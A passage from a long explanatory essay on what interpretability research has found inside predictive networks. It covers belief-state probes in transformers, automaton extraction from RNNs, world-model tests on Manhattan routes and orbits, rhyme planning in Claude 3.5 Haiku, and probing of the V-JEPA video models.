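chance that a 1 comes next    0      1/4      1/3      3/8      2/5
```

No two columns are the same, however far the table continues, so no finite list of states is complete. But the chance of a 1 after n zeros still has a short formula, n/(2n + 2).

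For some sources, counting is not enough. Shai and colleagues used one called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about which state Mess3 is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The equation for updating these beliefs is still exact, and its three tables contain only 27 numbers.

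Such an equation counts as an explicit rule, since anyone can apply it without a network. Dreyfus thought that skill can't be captured in rules, partly because there are too many situations to list. The equation weakens that reason, because it gives the right expectation even for pasts that nobody has listed. It doesn't address his example of the horse with an allergy, because somebody still has to decide in advance which hidden states and symbols there are.

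### Beliefs inside transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether a network's activity encodes an ideal observer's beliefs. They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from Mess3, without telling it about the hidden states. For each sequence, they calculated the observer's exact belief and recorded the 64 numbers that made up the activity in the network's last layer. They then used linear regression, the simplest kind of probe, to predict the belief from the activity, and the predictions reproduced the fractal.

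A probe using 64 numbers might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several checks. A probe fitted to a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each went with the wrong sequence, the fractal collapsed to a point. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, so the network's design alone did not produce it.

To test whether a network represents information about symbols beyond the next one, Shai and colleagues used a source that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this source can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Mess3 can't be used for this test because its next-symbol probabilities already determine the belief.

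Here the probe failed on each layer separately but succeeded on all the layers together. The distances between beliefs in the network's activity closely followed the distances between the true beliefs, with an R² of 0.95. (R² is the share of variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) They followed the distances between next-symbol probabilities much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. Training rewarded only predicting the next symbol, but the activity also kept differences that matter later. Shai and colleagues explain this by noting that any difference in the distant future eventually becomes a difference in the next symbol.

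This is evidence that the network's beliefs can be decoded, but Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether it has a circuit for updating them. The network also didn't have to store its beliefs in a form that linear regression can read. A transformer with hand-set weights predicts the three-bit source perfectly, but its beliefs can't be read off linearly.

The network's intermediate steps may also differ from the equation's. The equation processes symbols one at a time, while a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from many earlier positions at once. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), this difference changes the ideal belief updates in specific ways. A complete description of the network would have to include those changes.

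### Beliefs in ready-made language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for beliefs in six language models not trained on such sources. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, all of them F, Q or sometimes V. They designed 30 of the 40 sources for the study, so those are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. In the best layer for each source and model, the probe's R² was between 0.83 and 0.99.

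They also intervened at the last ten letters of the prompt, replacing the activity for the current belief with the activity for another. The models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief implies. Inserting a random belief did not produce the target predictions.

The typical model, however, predicted only about as well as a rule that looks at the last three to five letters. Its activity contained enough information to do better, so some of what the probe found did not reach the output. Changing a belief also usually changes the probabilities for the next letter, but Balcells and colleagues altered parts of a belief that don't affect those probabilities and traced the change through later layers. They could not establish whether it affected predictions further ahead, as an expectation about a ball hidden for two seconds would have to.

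The match is looser in ordinary-looking text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a variable with eight possible values in documents and trains a model on them. A linear probe on the best layer identified the variable's current value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. The probe's R² for the whole belief was 0.49.

### Extracting an automaton

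Some networks only accept or reject a string of symbols. For these, two beginnings of a string belong to the same state if, whatever symbols follow, the network accepts both completed strings or rejects both. A machine with finitely many such states is a finite automaton. Its rules specify the next state for each current state and symbol, and which states mean "accept".

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract automata by asking a trained network questions. One of their test languages contains every string of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. The method tries different continuations after each past and records whether the network accepts the result:

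```
past     add nothing    add 0    add 0 0
1            yes          yes       yes
0            yes          yes       no
0 0          yes          no        no
0 0 0        no           no        no
```

The four rows differ, so the automaton needs four states. The past 1 0 0 gives the same row as 0 0, so it needs no state of its own. Once the table is complete, the method builds the smallest automaton that fits it and looks for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. To find one, it compares the automaton with a rough division of the network's activity into regions. If those two disagree about a string, the network's output for that string shows which one to correct. If the automaton is wrong, the method adds the string to the table and tries again.

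This method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues then trained networks of several sizes on harder languages, defined by random ten-state automata with three symbols. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test strings on average, even for strings 1,000 symbols long. No rules extracted from an image classifier have come close to that fidelity on a comparable share of the network, but these networks had learned from sources with only ten states.

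Balanced brackets were harder because an automaton needs a separate state for each depth of nesting, so it can handle them only up to a fixed depth. Each automaton the method produced was right up to a certain depth, and each disagreement raised that depth by one, until it reached eight. The rule "add one for every opening bracket, subtract one for every closing bracket, never go below zero, and end at zero" is much shorter, works at any depth, and resembles the formula that counted zeros. An extraction method that allows only finite lists of states can therefore miss a short description.

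The method can also show that a network never learned the short rule behind its training data. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, using a rule that fits on one line, and it was right about all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds the method still hadn't found a small automaton that matched the network, and one with 134 states was about as accurate as guessing on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

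### One intersection, two sets of expectations

The definition of a predictive state also gives a test for networks that are too large for extraction. If two pasts lead to the same state, a network that has learned the source should allow the same continuations after both. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied this test to driving directions in Manhattan.

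In one study, transformers learned from routes written as sequences of turns, each beginning with a starting point and a destination. The state is the current intersection and the destination. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with varied traffic, and some from random walks through the streets.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same state, same continuations | Continuations that separate two states |
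|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first two columns of results suggest that the networks had learned the map. The third shows how often a network treated two routes to the same state alike. The last covers continuations that are possible from one state but not from another, and shows what share of them the network got right.

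The training data and the strictness of the test partly explain the poor result. Shortest routes give a network little evidence that legal but pointless turns are allowed. The test for routes to the same state counts it as a failure if the network allows even one continuation after one route but not after the other. But the network trained on random walks, which include pointless turns, still failed half the time.

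The failures also affected navigation. When Vafa and colleagues forced random detours on 1% of turns, the network trained on shortest routes completed only 69% of its journeys with legal turns, and with detours on 10% of turns it completed 8%. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% when half of its turns were detours. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by that network's routes, but the result had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. Routes from the true map with the same rate of random errors gave a much better drawing, so occasional errors can't explain the result.

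A game in Vafa and colleagues' paper shows why legal next moves are such weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the discs, makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards.

The Manhattan results also limit how much a successful probe can show about beliefs. A linear probe found the right intersection 99% of the time, even though the network often gave different continuations to two routes that led to the same intersection. Shai and colleagues' sources were much smaller. The three-bit source had at most 36 beliefs, compared with about 21 million combinations of intersection and destination in Manhattan. A small network may well track 36 beliefs almost perfectly, but that is little evidence of how it would handle millions.

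### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test on physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planets, and it predicted their orbits accurately even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then briefly trained it further to predict the force on the planet. If the network had organised its activity around the quantities in Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn this. Its predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them did not resemble Newton's law of gravity. The formula also changed depending on which solar systems the examples came from.

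A network could predict orbits correctly without representing force, just as Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that a network's inductive biases (the kinds of pattern it tends to learn from limited data) influence whether it learns the mechanism behind what happens or just a way to predict it.

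But the 2025 study also included a test closer to predictive states. The researchers retrained the network on many small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the planets' relative positions, speeds and masses. A network that grouped pasts by these quantities would give related answers for similar states, but this one did so only weakly. Retraining changes the weights, so it may have caused some of the failure.

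Networks trained on Othello made a more specific error, tending to group different boards together when the same moves were legal next. This is the mistake of treating 0 1 and 1 0 as the same past because the next symbol is equally uncertain after both.

### A rhyme before its line

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the source and could calculate what the network ought to expect. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for expectations in a model trained on ordinary text, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended in "starving rabbit".

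Lindsey and colleagues traced the rhyming word back using a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the model's units. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model had candidate rhymes before it began the line, rather than finding one near the end.

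The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" inside the model and strengthened "green", which changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. When they suppressed only "rabbit", the words leading up to the rhyme also changed to suit "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. One line ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature may stand for the animal as well as the word.

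The interventions are good evidence that the model uses these features, which represent a word several steps ahead. The experiments on beliefs could not settle whether a model does this. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their tools gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used simpler methods on many models and could also change which rhyme a model produced.

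Two candidate words are still a small part of a predictive state, which would include a probability for every possible second line. They also concern the model's own output, and preparing for "rabbit" makes the model more likely to write it. By contrast, an observer's expectations don't affect when a ball comes out from behind a screen.

### What perception would need

All the evidence so far comes from sequences of symbols and, except for the rhymes, from sources the researchers knew completely. Perception satisfies neither condition. A black-and-white picture of only 10 by 10 pixels can have more than 10³⁰ different forms, so nobody could write out a table T(x) for each one. Writing down the expectations exactly would instead require formulas for how a scene changes and how it produces a picture. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) likewise states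 that using an exact belief to predict and act perfectly requires known models of how the world changes and how it produces observations. Programmers have such models for the scenes they simulate, but nobody has them for a real street.

Even with the formulas, the exact belief might not fit into the network. Shai and colleagues expect that for board games and natural language, representing it would take more numbers than a transformer's activity contains. The network would then have to drop part of the belief, so an equation for the ideal observer would describe the network only approximately. To describe the network itself, researchers would also have to find out what it drops.

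A simulated ball behind a screen would be a manageable first case. Suppose that the ball is equally likely to come out in the first, second or third frame after it vanishes. An empty frame is also evidence, so the belief changes even though the picture doesn't:

```
                       due in frame 1   due in frame 2   due in frame 3
ball has vanished           1/3              1/3              1/3
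frame 1 is empty             0               1/2              1/2
frame 2 is empty             0                0                1
```

A probe should find these three beliefs in the network's activity. The network should also predict the same continuations for films that begin differently but lead to the same belief, a test that the driving networks failed. If a researcher replaces the second belief with the third, the network should predict one more empty frame before the ball returns.

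This definition doesn't fully capture Husserl's horizon, because what someone expects to see of a house depends on which way they walk. Mathematicians have extended it to such cases by putting two pasts in the same state only if they give the same probabilities for what follows every possible course of action. Kim stresses that, without further assumptions, a network can't learn these states just by predicting what it is shown. If the camera moves left around the house in every training film, the network can predict all the films perfectly without its state determining what would appear if the camera moved right.

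## What has been found inside networks that learn by predicting video?

V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, two networks from Meta, learn from video by predicting parts of it that are hidden during training. Their training includes no labels or laws of physics. Nobody could write out the exact probabilities of everything their videos might show next, so researchers have instead shown the networks films of simple events, such as balls rolling behind screens, and looked for expectations in the networks' activity.

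### Predicting activity instead of pixels

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the training. Each step goes roughly like this:

1. A computer cuts a video clip into patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. The encoder, which is the first part of the network, turns the visible patches into activity.
3. The predictor, which is the second part, receives this activity and the positions of the hidden patches, and forecasts the activity for each hidden patch.
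4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to shrink the difference between the forecasts and the copy's activity for the hidden patches.

The encoder could make this task trivial by outputting zeros for every clip. The copy helps prevent that because training doesn't adjust its weights directly, and they are instead a running average of the encoder's past weights. V-JEPA 2 learned this way from over a million hours of video, and its largest encoder has about a billion weights.

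A network that predicts pixels has to guess the position of every blade of grass in a field. V-JEPA 2 can leave the grass out of its activity and concentrate on what it can predict, such as the path of a moving object. But the training doesn't specify what to keep. The encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, as *Predictive Closure* (2026) points out, so if the encoder ignores a ball's colour, the predictor never has to forecast it.

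A network's training targets also limit what it can learn about motion. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) argues that related networks of any size can't identify velocity if each target is a single frame. A frame of a ball moving left can be identical to a frame of a ball moving right. V-JEPA 2 avoids this problem because its targets come from whole clips.

Assran and colleagues also trained a second predictor, on 62 hours of robot video, to forecast the next frame from earlier frames and the robot's action. This predictor is closer to a horizon than the original because its forecasts depend on what the robot does. The studies below examine networks without the second predictor.

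### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what infants expect by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted this test for V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They showed the network pairs of videos that differed in one event, such as whether a ball that rolled behind a screen came out again. V-JEPA's predictor forecasts the encoder's activity for the coming frames, and surprise is defined as the distance between this forecast and the encoder's actual activity once the frames arrive.

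Suppose that the activity consists of two numbers, the first for "ball" and the second for "some other object":

```
                       forecast      observed    surprise
ball comes out        (0.9, 0.1)      (1, 0)       0.2
nothing comes out     (0.9, 0.1)      (0, 0)       1.0
```

The network passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video than for the possible one. V-JEPA passed on 98% of the pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel; guessing would give 50% in each. Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did only slightly better than networks with random weights.

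The comparison with the language models is not exact. Because these models produce text, the researchers asked them which video was impossible instead of measuring their surprise. For every model and property, the researchers also chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best score, so the results show each model's best performance, not its typical performance.

Results for separate properties come from a smaller version of V-JEPA, averaged over five training runs:

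| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Objects persist when hidden | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys | Objects keep their shape | 84% | 52% |
| GRASP | Objects need support | 98% | 58% |
| GRASP | Objects fall | 75% | 55% |
| GRASP | Objects persist when hidden | 71% | 54% |
| InfLevel | Objects persist when hidden | 72% | 53% |

The last column shows why the comparison with random weights matters: some benchmarks contain visual differences that let even an untrained network pick the right answer. V-JEPA was not significantly better than random weights at detecting changes of colour, impossible collisions or solid objects passing through each other, so it is risky to assume that it predicts a wall behind the screen will stop the ball. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the low frame rate of its video input.

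In the example above, there would be no surprise if a blue ball came out instead of a red one, because neither number stands for colour. V-JEPA's weakness with colour might have a similar cause, but the scores can't establish that. They show that V-JEPA has some expectations about hidden objects, but not what those expectations consist of.

### A change a third of the way through

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied the encoders of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAEv2. They averaged each layer's activity over all the patches of a film and trained a linear probe to tell possible IntPhys films from impossible ones. They also used more powerful probes that keep the patches separate.

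In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes did little better than guessing. About a third of the way through, accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%, regardless of the network's size or which rule the film broke. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and then declined towards the output.

To test whether many kinds of information simply become available at this depth, Joseph and colleagues trained probes for other tasks. Probes for detecting whether a film's frames were in the wrong order showed a similar rise, but probes for counting objects, classifying photographs and recognising actions did not. The change seems to concern tasks that require following events through time.

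To test how the network represents motion, the researchers made 392 films of a single ball rolling in a straight line, varying its direction (eight options), speed (seven) and starting position (seven) across the films. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction reliably only from the emergence zone onwards.

In the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, the earlier layers contain some information about the ball's direction, but it is scattered over the patches. This changes sharply between layers 7 and 8. From layer 8 on, a probe can read the direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the picture also works on the other half.

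### Does the encoder contain a physics engine?

A physics engine is the part of a video game that moves objects around. It stores a few numbers for each object and updates them at every step:

```
velocity = velocity + acceleration × time
position = position + velocity × time
```

Some psychologists think people understand everyday physics with something like a physics engine, while others think people rely on many separate rules of thumb. Joseph and colleagues tested five assumptions one might make about a network containing a physics engine, and concluded that the evidence counts against all five.

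Probes could decode velocity and acceleration at the same depth in the network, and could decode acceleration fairly well even in early layers. This appears to conflict with the assumption that the network computes velocity first, since acceleration is a change in velocity. But every ball in the films used for acceleration starts from rest and speeds up steadily, so its average speed is proportional to its acceleration, and a probe could succeed by decoding average speed alone.

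Physics engines also usually store velocity as a horizontal and a vertical part. A ball moving at 5 metres a second might have a horizontal velocity of 3 and a vertical velocity of 4. The encoder seems closer to storing a speed of 5 and a direction of 53 degrees, because the speed becomes available several layers before the direction. This is evidence against the encoder working like a typical physics engine, but it could still work like one written to use speed and direction.

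A third assumption is that each object has its own place in memory. In V-JEPA 2, patches all over the picture come to encode the ball's direction, but the films show only one ball, so they don't test whether the network stores different objects separately. Joseph and colleagues found the same rise with films of several objects, but the probes then accounted for much less of the variation in velocity.

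### Shared quantities

A physics engine calculates a ball's direction once and uses it for everything, so in a network that worked this way, judging a film impossible should draw on the same activity that represents the direction. Joseph and colleagues compared the parts of activity space used by their probes for the ball's direction and their probes for impossible films. At layer 8, the direction probes covered 136 of 1,024 dimensions. These captured 13% of what the impossible-film probes used, which is about the overlap expected by chance from a random set of that size.

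This shows only that the network keeps the two results in different places. Joseph and colleagues take it to rule out reuse, but a program could calculate one result from the other and still store them separately. For example, it might detect a ball that suddenly reverses by comparing its direction before and after, then store whether the motion is impossible as a separate yes or no. Probes for direction and for the answer would then find different variables.

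Changing the network gives better evidence. Some of the attention heads in the emergence zone, which mix information between patches, draw mainly on patches that are close together in space and time. Joseph and colleagues blocked the exchange between nearby patches in these layers and measured how well probes still worked:

| Exchange blocked between patches that are close in | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Photographs |
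|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 0.97 | 78% | 34% |
| Space | 0.93 | 62% | 34% |
| Time | 0.83 | 52% | 30% |
| Space and time | 0.14 | 62% | 33% |

Both abilities depend on local processing, while classifying photographs hardly does. The two abilities also do not decline together. In the third row, the probe still reads direction fairly well, but the judgement has fallen almost to chance. In the last row, the probe can barely read direction, yet the judgement is still better than chance. The judgement therefore does not depend only on a readable direction, although the network may use direction for part of it.

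### How many numbers does a direction need?

The fifth assumption is that the network stores a quantity like direction compactly. Two numbers would be enough, as they are for the orientation of curves. Joseph and colleagues found units whose preferred directions cover the full 360 degrees and form a ring. But changing only the ring did not change the direction a probe read from the network.

They then trained a probe for direction, removed the part of the activity it used, and repeated this on what was left until the probes failed. They estimate that direction takes up 40 to 50 dimensions in the emergence zone and up to 80 near the output, although the appendix gives 136 for layer 8. The judgement about impossible films takes up about 20 dimensions.

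Repeated probing can overstate how many dimensions a network uses to represent a quantity. Suppose one unit's activity is *x* and another unit is always silent, so their joint activity is (*x*, 0). A probe with weights 1 and 0.75 reads *x* perfectly, because the second weight multiplies zero. Removing the direction that this probe uses leaves (0.36*x*, −0.48*x*), from which a second probe can read *x* again. The procedure therefore counts two dimensions, although the network used only one. Real probes fitted to a few hundred films in 1,024 dimensions are likely to have small errors of this kind in their weights.

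A steering experiment makes it more plausible that the code is spread out. Joseph and colleagues altered the activity at layer 8 to make films of balls rolling in each of the eight directions register as rolling at 90 degrees. They checked the result with a separate probe trained on other films. Before the change, its readings were on average 83 degrees from the target. Using one to five of the steering probes still left an error of more than 50 degrees, but using twenty reduced it to 12.

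Such a code partly supports both sides. It resembles the shared patterns Freeman reported for smells in rabbits, and anyone looking for a single unit that means "rolling left" would misunderstand it. A programmer who expected a short list of stored quantities wouldn't find one either, as Dreyfus would have predicted.

A weighted sum of the network's activity gives the ball's direction. Researchers know at which layer this information becomes available, and they can change the direction the network represents to within about 12 degrees of the one they choose. Dreyfus also doubted that anyone could interpret the parts of such a system as standing for things, and these results count against that doubt.

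The study does not give a rule for how the first eight layers compute the direction, and Joseph and colleagues say they have not found a complete circuit. Their steering experiment also does not fully test whether the model uses the direction, because they measured success with a probe and did not check whether V-JEPA 2's own predictor then forecast the ball in a different place.

### Making a film seem impossible

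Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried to change the judgement of whether a film is physically possible. He trained a probe to detect impossible IntPhys films from the activity of VideoMAE-base, a small network that predicts pixels. The probe's weights define a direction in activity space, called a concept activation vector. Adding five times this vector to the activity at layer 5 made the probe classify every film as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify every film as possible. Alam concludes that the network's physical reasoning can be steered.

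The conclusion doesn't follow, because the same probe was used both to get the vector and to measure its effect. Suppose a probe has the weights 3 and 4. Scaled to length 1, its vector is (0.6, 0.8), and five times that is (3, 4). Adding this to any activity raises the probe's score by 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. The score would rise by the same amount whatever the film showed, even if the network had random weights.

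Alam also reports that adding the vector works at layers 0 to 5 but not at layers 6 to 11, and takes this to show where the network represents physics. But the probe reads layer 5, so changes to later layers cannot affect its result. The probe was also only 70% accurate to begin with, and a probe on the first layer did almost as well, so accuracy did not rise sharply as it did in V-JEPA 2.

A better test would be to change VideoMAE's activity and then have its decoder fill in the missing pixels. If the change made the network predict impossible events, the decoder might produce a ball that vanishes. Alam proposes connecting the method to a decoder as future work.

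### Eight symbols for a million numbers

Sorting a video network's activity into a small number of types might reveal any symbols it contains. Liu (2026) did this with V-JEPA 2 in *Probing the Latent World*. The encoder represents each of the 1,568 patches in a 16-frame clip with 1,024 numbers. Liu trained a converter that compresses each patch's numbers and replaces them with the nearest of eight learned symbols. The most common symbol among the patches becomes the symbol for the whole clip.

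The clips showed five actions, with at most ten clips of each:

| Action | Symbol 5 | Symbol 4 | Symbol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery | about 100% | | |
| High jump | about 100% | | |
| Bowling | about 90% | about 10% | |
| Flying a kite | about 90% | about 10% | |
| Marching | about 70% | about 20% | about 10% |

All five actions share the same main symbol, but Liu finds highly significant differences between three pairs of actions and suggests that V-JEPA 2 represents the actions as variations on a common core. However, the statistical tests treat patches as independent observations. Liu acknowledges that patches from the same clip are not independent, so the real sample is closer to nine or ten clips per action, and a single clip makes up about 10% of it.

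The symbols also carry only 0.04 bits of information for telling archery from bowling, and 0.12 bits for telling archery from marching. Telling either pair apart every time would take 1 bit. Some of this information may be about the surroundings, since archers tend to be outdoors and bowlers indoors.

Liu argues that the symbols must reflect V-JEPA 2's own structure, because its weights stayed fixed and the converter never saw the names of the actions. This is partly right, since any difference between the symbols for two actions has to come from the encoder's activity, or from differences between the clips that survive in it. Liu compared the results with random noise but not with an untrained encoder, which might also have preserved such differences. But the converter sets the boundaries between symbols, much as the sparse autoencoder set the slices of the circle of orientations.

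Liu's tests show that the results depend heavily on how the network's activity is converted into symbols. When the patches of each frame were averaged before conversion, only 5% of the available symbols were used, and the difference between archery and bowling was no longer significant. Two of the three training settings Liu tried for the converter also made the symbols collapse. Liu accepts that sorting activity into symbols may impose boundaries that the activity doesn't have, and plans to test larger sets of symbols. For now, the eight symbols are better evidence about the converter than about how V-JEPA 2 itself categorizes video.

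### Opening the predictor

Joseph, Alam and Liu all studied encoders. When a probe judges whether an IntPhys film is impossible, the encoder has already processed the whole film, including the frame in which a cube turns into a cone. Recognising an impossible event after it happens is different from expecting something else beforehand, and in V-JEPA 2 the predictor produces the forecasts.

Joseph and colleagues trained new predictors on the activity of each encoder layer and tested them for surprise at impossible films. Predictors trained on the middle layers did best, but even one trained on the first layer did well, even though probes could not detect impossible films from that layer's activity. The predictor can apparently compute a good deal itself, so studying the encoder alone may miss part of what the network predicts.

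*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested how well V-JEPA 2's predictor retains hidden objects. In videos where a box closes over an object, a linear probe could read the object almost perfectly from the encoder's activity, but once the box had closed, the same probe found it in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes. If an object was moving when it disappeared, most versions of the predictor represented it as absent within about two to four frames. One version kept it for up to 1.1 seconds, but only when the researchers hid as much of the video as in training. That is still shorter than the two seconds the slow ball in the earlier example spends behind its screen.

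The way V-JEPA 2 learns might explain part of this. Its training penalises the absolute difference between forecast and target, and the best forecast under that penalty is the middle value of the possible outcomes. Suppose that a hidden ball is equally likely to be in any of three patches, and that a patch's activity is 1 with the ball and 0 without it:

```
                     patch 1   patch 2   patch 3
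ball in patch 1         1         0         0
ball in patch 2         0         1         0
ball in patch 3         0         0         1
best forecast           0         0         0
```

If a ball must be in one of three places, a predictor that gives only one answer can't represent that uncertainty, and its best forecast contains no ball. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) describes versions that forecast a distribution over possible future states instead, which brings them closer to predictive states. But uncertainty about position can't explain why V-JEPA 2 also lost most of the objects that were standing still.

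The predictor does better when only part of a picture is covered. *The JEPA Predictor* (2026) used the predictors of V-JEPA 2 and of I-JEPA, a related network for still images, to fill in the activity for covered regions. With the heavier covering, I-JEPA's predictor gave an accuracy about 25 percentage points higher than averaging the activity of visible patches. The benefit disappeared when the covered patches were scattered at random. So these predictors have learned something about how the visible part of a picture continues behind an obstacle. This is closer to expecting a house to continue behind a tree than to expecting a ball that has gone out of sight to reappear.

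A model can also score well at predicting the future while predicting very little. In a test where guessing would give 9%, V-JEPA 2.1, a later version, scored 74%. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) compared this with a control that used the same encoder without running the predictor, in effect assuming that the scene would not change. The control scored 44%, so about 29 points of the full score come from the predictor. With a one-second window, a control of this kind did better than both V-JEPA 2 models in the comparison.

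These results make it harder to treat surprise as proof that a network keeps track of a hidden object. They don't strictly contradict V-JEPA's 98% score on IntPhys, because they concern later versions, other videos and other measures. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, V-JEPA 2 at first failed with objects carried inside a moving container. It no longer failed after 3,000 more training steps for the predictor alone, so the unchanged encoder had already been supplying the necessary information. The extra training also raised the IntPhys score, but that improvement did not track the predictor's predictions about the hidden object, as measured by the probe.
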